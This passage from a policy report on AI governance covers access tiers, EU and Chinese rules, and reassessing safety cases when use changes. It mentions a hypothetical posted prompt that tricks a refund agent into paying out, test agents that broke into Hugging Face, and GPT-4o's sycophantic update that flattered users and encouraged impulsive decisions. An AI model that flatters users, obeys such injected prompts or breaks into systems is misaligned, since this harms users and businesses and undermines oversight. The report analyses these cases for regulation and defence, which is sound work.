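Fairness between defenders is a harder problem. Mythos 5.1 went first to US organisations, and individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red. A volunteer who maintains software used by millions may need the strongest model more than a large bank does, but have less chance of getting it. Developers can reply that they have to start with users they can check, and that anyone may now use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but it weakens the longer the same organisations keep their advantage, particularly since attackers can use any available open model.

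Identity checks put a different burden on users. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a policy, in force since July, that lets Anthropic require an identity document and a selfie, including facial measurements. People with the best reasons for anonymity lose the most, as they do with the checks for adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors. Checks are easier to justify for access to a dangerous ability that few people need than for ordinary use.

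The most serious objection to separate access channels is that a handful of companies now have the power to decide which banks, laboratories and countries get the strongest tools first. OpenAI's criteria, for example, leave it a lot of discretion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes giving this decision to outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. It divides AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to all, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require more identification from users as the systems' abilities grow. The most capable systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use.

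In this scheme, a system's tier is the highest one indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its declared use and safety record. A model with modest capabilities could therefore belong in the top tier because it controls a power grid. Declaring a harmless purpose cannot lower the tier that a system's abilities require.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that developers can assign tiers quickly but without independent verification, and that rules set by law are authoritative but slow. They prefer an independent body that certifies tiers against published evidence. The proposal is untested, and it would give that body power of its own as well as check the power of developers. The June export order shows that a government can close a channel worldwide in a day. It might be sensible for outside bodies to publish the criteria and hear appeals, while developers carry out the checks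 and answer for mistakes.

Researchers have a similar complaint. Anthropic offers discounted plans to scientists after verifying that they lead research at an accredited university or nonprofit institute, but this verification does not by itself loosen the filters. At launch, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models, because Fable blocks professional questions in biology and drug development. The life sciences programme is meant to fix this, but by September it had enrolled only its first participants.

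Safety researchers face a further difficulty because testing a filter looks much like attacking it. Someone who sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt to measure how often one works would look like the attacker in Anthropic's example to a monitoring system. Toh and Jain would require developers to provide special access for auditors and testers in both upper tiers. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo and others provide some of this access, but OpenAI chose those assessors, and other researchers have no comparable right to it.

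All of these arrangements depend on the developer running the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, users no longer need to apply for access, and nobody can refuse them.

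## Rules triggered by use, reach or permissions

A developer can rewrite the terms of its access channels in days, as OpenAI did with Daybreak in November. Laws are harder to change, and several apply regardless of a model's ability. They impose duties when a system does a certain job, when enough people use it, or when it acts without a person's approval. In most cases, the company that would bear the duty is the first to judge whether it applies.

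### Use: the purpose a company declares

Medical device law has worked this way for decades. In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Regulators look for that intention in the label, the instructions, the advertising and the maker's clinical evaluation. An app that photographs moles is probably not a medical device if the company presents it as a photo diary. If the company advertises that the app can tell users which moles look cancerous, it is a medical device and the company has to show that it works, even though both versions could run on the same image model. American law has a similar concept of "intended use", but the Food and Drug Administration can also infer the intention from the product's design or the way the company distributes it, so a disclaimer on the label offers less protection.

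The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the same idea to AI in general. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, which for the medical practices' assistant is the software firm. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties.

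Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk through EU product safety law, which covers machinery and medical devices, or through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement first, but it could not exempt software that ranks job applicants by calling it a filing aid, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Other cases are less clear. The infrastructure entry covers safety components, so a system that advises control-room staff would probably count if it helped to protect people or equipment, but perhaps not if it only forecast demand.

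The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about them.

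The medical practice's assistant would not normally be high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients but not sorting mail or booking appointments. If the practice started using the assistant for triage, the practice could legally become the system's provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that Article 25 of the Act can turn a deployer into a provider in this way. This makes it hard to blame a software firm for a use it ruled out, and a deployer cannot avoid the rules by ignoring the label. But the heaviest duties, including technical documentation and risk management, would then fall on a doctor's office that has never seen the model's training data.

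The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity, so when a person asks a chatbot about chest pain at home, no deployer has a duty to oversee the answer. The Oxford trial of medical advice tested this kind of use.

Most of the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to a table from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime. The extra time may be useful, since IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a consultant before the postponement, describes deployers who think the duties are their vendor's job.

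### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. For users they know are minors, operators must also provide a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

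The definition depends partly on what the chatbot can do for a lonely user, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT could plausibly meet it. An operator could most easily avoid the rules through an exemption for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. That exemption should be hard to claim for a product that people also use as a friend, however it is advertised. The word "knows" is a more worrying weakness, because an operator that never tries to estimate ages has fewer users it knows to be minors, and so fewer duties, than one that builds an age-prediction system.

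China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Providers must take effective measures to identify minors. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other such services to children under 14. They must also remind any user of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user is clearly in mortal danger.

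Customer service, work assistants and educational tools fall outside these rules as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A homework helper that starts to comfort its users could therefore come under the rules even if its label stayed the same. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in a Chinese law journal article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, that the definitions are imprecise and the regulated parties unclear. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers of the service, and would consider a user's mental state when identifying vulnerable people. This second proposal would address a gap in the rules, which require help for anyone in an evident crisis but base their standing protections on age. A depressed adult therefore gets few of those protections until the danger is plain.

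### Reach: three ways to count users

Rules based on reach need a number, and the three main examples get it from different places.

| Rule | Who counts | Number that matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The service reports its own users | 45 million a month in the EU | Risk assessment and mitigation, audits, data access for researchers |
| China's rules on human-like AI | The provider | 1 million registered or 100,000 active a month | A safety assessment sent to the provincial regulator |
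| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | The European Commission, when it considers a model | No number is decisive by itself | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was the first such designation for an AI chatbot. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the decision rests on figures the companies declared. ChatGPT's figure was an average over the six months to March 2026.

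OpenAI had already disclosed 120.4 million users of ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, nearly three times the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the open question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. That question delayed the rule far more than any dispute over numbers, because the legal category was written before chatbots existed. The designation came ten months after the disclosure, and the new duties begin only in January 2027.

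ChatGPT crossed the DSA's user threshold only because of its search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that search users are only part of its EU audience, and that most people experience it as a chat that need not search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled this. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. If the Commission excludes ChatGPT's chat function in the same way, a conversation about suicide could fall outside the assessment unless the model searched the web. A chatbot with no web search might have 100 million EU users and fit neither of the law's categories.

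Under the broader view, the rules would cover harms that capability thresholds do not. OpenAI would have to assess effects on minors and mental well-being, and independent auditors would check its work. Vetted researchers could request data, perhaps including the records behind OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis.

China's final rules on human-like interactive AI services kept the two user thresholds from the draft. Mayer Brown (2026) reported the draft figures, and the same figures appear in Article 22 of City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the rules as issued on 10 April. One threshold is 100,000 users, or about one person in 14,000 in China, so the rule reaches services that are tiny by EU standards.

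China's user threshold also matters less than it seems, because a provider must do the same kind of assessment before launch and after a major change in technology. The assessment covers how the service handles users in extreme distress, how long people use it and how old they are. App stores must check that the provider has done the assessment before they list its app.

A user count works better as one trigger among several, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shopping assistant has 50 million monthly users, each with a one in ten million chance of serious harm in a year. A companion app has 90,000 users, most of them lonely teenagers, each with a one in 1,000 chance. In a year, the shopping assistant would seriously harm about five people and the companion app about 90. A rule that applied only above 45 million users, or even above 100,000, would not cover the companion app.

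A user threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. One provider could run ten companion apps with 90,000 monthly users each, and Article 22 has no rule for adding them together. Fines would do little to deter this, since they are capped at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities' power to order a service to close is a stronger deterrent.

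The AI Act uses reach more cautiously, to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, an indirect measure of ability. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the market, which is presumed to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

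It is unclear whether reach alone could be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, mentions models with "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high capability. But the same recital starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and the Act's definition also ties systemic risk to such capabilities. The question would arise for a model of ordinary ability used by thousands of banks. Registered users are also a poor measure of reach for models with published weights, because people who download a model need not register with its developer.

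### Permissions: whether a person still decides

Few laws are based on what a system may do on its own, but the EU's data protection regulation has had such a rule since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The organisation must have a recognised ground, such as the person's consent, and in most cases must let that person ask for human review. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

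Annex XIII of the AI Act takes into account the permissions given to AI agents. The European Commission has written that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act, groups sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and "affordances and other sources". The last group includes access to tools and critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of the people affected.

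Affordances matter less when a developer decides how much risk to accept. Measure 4.1 of the Code, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires developers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A developer can therefore consider a model's tools carefully and still use tiers that a change in tools would not affect.

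Some researchers would use autonomy as the trigger. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent throughout to an observer who can only watch or stop it. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable model could run at the lowest level. An outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. Autonomy can also raise a system's tier in Toh and Jain's tiered access scheme, described earlier.

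A rule triggered by an agent's level of autonomy would fit the risk well, because autonomy determines whether anyone can stop an error in time. It would be hard to enforce, because a user can change the level mid-task and most regulators would never know. An approver who accepts every action is also, in practice, an observer, and the Claude Code data suggest that people drift toward this on their own.

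A permission rule is easier to enforce where the action passes through an institution that already has legal duties. EU payment law generally requires a bank to check a customer's identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone, before making an electronic payment. The bank applies this check whether a person or an agent fills in the form, so nobody has to classify the agent first. However, small payments are often exempt, and an agent that controls both the browser and the phone can defeat the check.

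### Company frameworks that look at the use

METR compared the twelve frontier safety policies that companies had published by December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The exceptions were NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver.

- NVIDIA, the chip maker, which also develops models, assigns risk categories according to a model's capabilities, its intended use and its level of autonomy. Ability is one of three inputs instead of the gate to the others.
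- Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, concentrates on malicious uses such as malware and on harmful outputs such as insecure code or illegally discriminatory decisions. These are much closer to its customers' ordinary problems than weapons are.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, separates loss of control from misuse. For misuse, it considers whether a system has a general or a special purpose and how much it needs guardrails, and the outcome can range from release with monitoring to no release.

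These frameworks come closer to covering the harms in this report's examples, but METR's comparison shows that none of the three commits the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities. NVIDIA's has conditions for halting development only, Naver's for halting deployment only, and Cohere's for neither. Three companies are too few to prove that attention to use weakens a framework, and none of them was competing to build the most capable model. Still, a score that combines several factors leaves more room for a favourable judgement than a capability threshold does. A company can also lower its score by describing the intended use more narrowly, as a maker can under device law.

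Regulation is pushing the other companies' policies both toward capability thresholds and toward risks that a company's own criteria may exclude. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets that law and the EU Code. The new framework covers harmful manipulation because of a legal list of risks, although OpenAI's own criteria had excluded persuasion, a similar category, from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

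### Should the law regulate uses or models?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on context. The corresponding legal position is that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy took roughly this position in late 2023, when they proposed binding rules for applications and codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

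A rule about uses focuses on the targeting system and leaves the archive assistant alone. It also applies to a small, cheap model in a dangerous job, which a threshold based on training computation would not cover. It can rely on regulators who already understand the hazard, such as aviation and medical authorities.

The case against use-based rules is strongest where no lawful deployer exists. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon will not register the use or appoint a human overseer, and punishment afterwards cannot undo the harm. Only the developer, or whoever controls the necessary materials, can act beforehand. Use-based rules also start too late for an accident in testing. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customer and no intended purpose on any legal list.

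Supervision also takes more work when each user has its own duties. If 100,000 medical practices use one assistant and each spends one day a year on its duties, that adds up to more than 400 years of one person's work. The developer or the software firm could fix a flaw for all of them at once, which favours central duties for flaws that every practice shares. But neither can establish centrally whether a particular practice has two patients with nearly the same name.

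In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose avoiding both triggers for the most advanced AI and instead regulating companies that spend above a certain amount on research and development. The rules would then cover a company's security, internal use and testing practices even if none of its models crossed a threshold. This approach would have suited the July break-in well, but it would not address a small utility that gives an ordinary model control of its pumps.

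In practice, regulation rarely has to target only developers or only deployers, and the AI Act covers both. Developers know little about how their models are used, and deployers know little about the models themselves. A medical practice, for instance, cannot tell whether last week's odd reply was a rare slip or the effect of a new version. A rule that makes only one party responsible for assessing risk therefore asks for a judgement that party cannot make.

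It is more workable to give each party the duties it has the knowledge to perform and to make both pass on what the other needs. The AI Act partly does this. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build on them, providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions, and deployers must report problems back. However, under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, but need not inform the developer of the underlying model unless it is also the provider. If a new version of the model caused one serious incident at each of several unrelated products, every provider might see a single failure, and the developer would learn of the pattern only if the providers or the authorities chose to tell it.

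## Reassessing a model when its use changes

A developer that learns of a new use for its model has to decide whether to reassess the risk. The main published frameworks tie that decision mostly to changes in the model.

### What sets off a new assessment

Google carries out a full assessment against its critical levels before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the model's risk. After further training, staff check for this by comparing versions on factors such as size, the kinds of input they handle and general benchmark scores.

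Both conditions concern the model, so if a bank has used a model to summarise meetings and then lets the same version approve loans, Google's rules do not require a new assessment. Google monitors its models after release and says this may lead it to update its safety cases, but it writes safety cases only for models that have reached a critical level.

Google makes one exception, for its own use of its models. Once a model reaches Google's capability levels for AI research or stealth, the company must review the remaining risk before any "high-risk internal deployment", such as building internal security infrastructure. If a Google team moved such a model from tidying documents to building that infrastructure, it would need the review even if the model had not changed. Google can apply this rule more easily to internal use than to outside use because it can see what its own teams are doing.

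In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI promises a new risk assessment for models under the EU AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. One of its examples is a material increase in risk from a model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems". The wording may cover only OpenAI's own products, which would leave out the bank's loan software. The framework also covers only very large harms, on the scale that California's Senate Bill 53 uses.

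Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update its report on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if their abilities have not materially changed. OpenAI would therefore have to learn of a new use some other way. These rules may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting its main framework.

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports whether or not its models have changed. Of the three arrangements, this one is best for catching a gradual change in use, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the change first. But if a dangerous use begins just after a report, the next report could be six months away. Shorter intervals can lead to rushed testing. Under its first policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because staff were improving their methods, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the tests.

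Contract terms can cover a new use sooner than any of these assessments can. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic's latest usage policy requires customers in high-risk health, legal and financial work to have a person who can review and change Claude's recommendations. The requirement applies as soon as a customer enters one of those fields, but Anthropic may not know about the change.

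Developers have a good reason not to repeat their capability tests for every new use of a model. An unchanged model would get roughly the same score, and the tests take time that staff could spend on new models. Developers do need to reassess the part of the safety argument that concerns the deployment, but they can do that without testing the model for weapons skills again.

### Writing the limits into the safety case

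Reassessing a model is easier if the original safety argument states which deployment it covers, as a safety case is meant to do. In older safety-critical industries, according to Feakins and colleagues, engineers start a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on the release decision, and that one influential proposal covers only a specific "deployment window". A window at least gives the case an expiry date, but the model's use may change long before then.

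A more useful case would list the uses, tools, permissions and user groups it assumes, and the observations that would invalidate it. The person responsible could then check the current deployment against the list without reconstructing the whole argument. OpenAI already does some of this. When it accepts a model's risk under its governance framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. But it does not promise to share that record with customers, who are often the first to know that a condition has changed.

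Breaking the argument into separate claims also shows which parts a new use affects. Anthropic's August 2026 report separates its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities from its judgement that external use is less risky than internal use. If a government gave a model control of its computer networks, Anthropic would have to reconsider the judgement about external use but could probably keep the claim about covert abilities.

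Stating limits on use is hardest for the developer of a general-purpose model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that risk management normally begins by defining a system's purpose, boundaries, likely users and operating environment, and that most AI standards date from when systems were narrower. A developer that tries to list every use will miss some, and describing the use as "general assistance" sets no limit. The deployer can be far more specific, so its safety case should state most of the limits.

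Some researchers doubt that safety cases help. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Written limits partly answer this objection, because they commit the developer in advance to what evidence would count against its conclusion. But the developer chooses the limits, and could make them so loose that no observation would breach them.

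### A customer-service agent that starts to issue refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers questions about orders. After the agent has done this well for a year, the shop lets it issue refunds of up to $100.

| | What the original safety case assumes | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Answering questions about orders and returns | Also deciding who gets money back |
| Tools | Reads the order database | Also uses the payment system |
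| Permissions | Staff approve every refund | Refunds of up to $100 need no approval |
| Users | Customers with little to gain by deceiving it | Anyone who would like $100 |
| Observations that void the case | It reveals one customer's order to another, or more than 2% of sampled answers are wrong | Neither has happened |

The last row shows why a case needs more than a list of warning signs. The change in permissions voids the case on the day the shop switches refunds on, even though nothing has gone wrong and a manager who watches only for failures has no reason to act.

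The shop receives 100 refund requests a month for an average of $40. If the agent wrongly grants 2% of them, the shop loses $80 a month, which it can easily accept. Then someone posts a prompt online that gets a refund 60% of the time. If 500 people try it in a month and each asks for $100, the shop loses $30,000, although the agent handles honest requests as well as before.

The new assessment can be short, because the shop only has to examine what changed. It could have the agent recommend refunds for a month while staff make the decisions. This would measure mistakes on ordinary requests but not the effect of the posted trick, because cheats have little reason to try it until the agent controls the money. So the shop also needs testers who try to deceive the agent. If the payment system caps automatic refunds at $200 a day and sends the rest to staff, the agent cannot pay out more than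 $6,000 in a 30-day month, whatever tricks people post.

A developer has reason to reassess its model if thousands of customers change their use of it in the same way, because a single trick might then work on all of their agents. A change by one shop doesn't require a reassessment. Stein's figures suggest that payment tools are spreading fast, and a developer could choose to reassess when, for example, their share of its traffic doubles.

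### Noticing that the use has changed

**Staged release** means giving a model to a few users first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November and looking for misuse in between. This limits how many people an early failure can reach, but early users are often more expert than later ones. It also cannot catch a use that begins after the last stage.

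Usage analysis can show what people do with a model without staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which a model summarises each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries and names each group. Staff might then see that questions about medication had doubled in a month. To protect privacy, the system drops groups with too few users, so a dangerous use by one customer would probably not appear in the results. The analysis also covers only what people write, so it can't show whether a patient followed the advice.

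Incident reports can supply some of those outcomes. OpenAI lists its own monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. But people report only harm they notice and connect to the AI system. For example, a customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to report it.

**Deployers' notices** are the only one of these means that can reach a developer before the new use begins. A developer could require customers to tell it before they let an agent make payments or offer a product to children. OpenAI's list includes no separate channel for such notices. The list of changes to report would have to be short, because if 100,000 customers each sent four notices a year, staff would have about 1,100 a day to read. Some customers would also fail to send notices, because an employee can connect a new tool without telling whoever manages the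 contract.

Contracts without data retention and published weights weaken these methods to different degrees.

| | No data retention | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Works if early customers report problems | Works only before publication |
| Usage analysis | Can count requests as they pass, but cannot go back to them | Impossible for private copies |
| Incident reports | Work, but only the customer may have a record to check | Work, but the reporter may not know which model was involved |
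| Deployers' notices | Work if the contract requires them | Depend on goodwill or an open licence that is hard to enforce |

Anthropic now keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, but even that is a short time for spotting a gradual change. To compare this month with the same month last year, a developer needs to have kept totals, such as how often each type of tool ran. It can keep these without keeping any customer's text, so even customers who insist on zero retention might accept them.

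### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), shows how these signals work in practice. The update included several changes, among them a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

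Before release, the update generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon found that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It finished roughly four days after the release, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

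This was fast, and possible largely because OpenAI ran every copy and still had the old version. But the user comparison, a small staged release, had been misleading because people tend to like flattery, so their ratings were a poor measure of whether it was good for them.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had started asking for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery about a holiday plan does little harm, but it can do serious harm to someone who is thinking of stopping their medication. Reviewing how people used the product might have led OpenAI to test for sycophancy before the update, whatever GPT-4o's capability ratings were.

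Ten days before the release, OpenAI decided to leave persuasion to usage rules and monitoring (Fortune, 2025). The earlier persuasion tests might not have caught the flattery. Still, when a company relies on monitoring for such risks, some people will encounter the problem before the company detects it.

### How drug regulators handle a new use

Medicine has long had rules for new uses of an unchanged product. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for stated conditions, and a company that wants to market the same drug for another condition must submit new evidence. Doctors may still prescribe it for unapproved conditions, so new uses often begin before there is enough evidence to support them, as they do with AI.

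The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck began selling in 1999, shows that the system is valuable but slow. Merck ran a trial of about 2,600 people to test whether the drug could also prevent growths in the bowel. Those taking it had nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and the difference appeared only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. An earlier trial had raised concern about heart attacks in 2000, and millions of people had taken the drug by the time Merck withdrew it.

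Reports from doctors and patients miss most drug side effects. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that typically about 94% of reactions went unreported. Regulators therefore also search health records and order follow-up studies. Nobody has a comparable way to link a chatbot's advice to what later happened to the user, and a general-purpose model has no list of approved uses to compare with how people actually use it.

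A developer that hosts its model has an advantage over a drug maker because it can watch requests as they arrive and replace every copy within a day, while a recalled pill may stay in a bathroom cabinet for years. Developers lose much of this advantage when they publish a model's weights, because downloaded copies may also stay in use for years.

### How far a release can be undone

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe what a developer can do when it discovers a danger after release. It can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They recommend that developers keep control over access, prepare teams and plans, and agree in advance with downstream customers that such corrections may happen. They leave out openly published models because developers largely cannot enforce these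 restrictions on them.

Shutting a model down is often the wrong choice once others depend on it. In the earlier example of 100,000 medical practices, a two-week shutdown would prevent about seven leaks of patients' details and leave staff to handle 70 million messages. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail, so that a person checks each draft, would prevent many of the same leaks with much less disruption. A shutdown makes more sense if the flaw could help someone build a weapon, because a single failure could do more harm than the shutdown.

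Going back to an older version of a model can also cause problems. A software firm may have rewritten its instructions to suit the new model, and in the Oxford experiment the same instructions had very different effects on different models. The firm therefore has reason to test its product again after a rollback.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected every user because Anthropic could not check nationality. This shows that a developer can limit a restriction to certain users only if it can identify them, so it has to record the relevant information beforehand. Customers went without both models for at least two weeks. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could switch to those if their products worked with them.

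Dependence can be personal as well as commercial. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Although the objections were not about safety, they suggest that users would put strong pressure on a developer that had to withdraw a popular companion for good.

Deployers can make withdrawing a model less disruptive by keeping an already tested backup model or staff who can still do the work by hand. The shop in the refund example could check its readiness by switching the agent off for an afternoon every few months and seeing whether staff can keep up.
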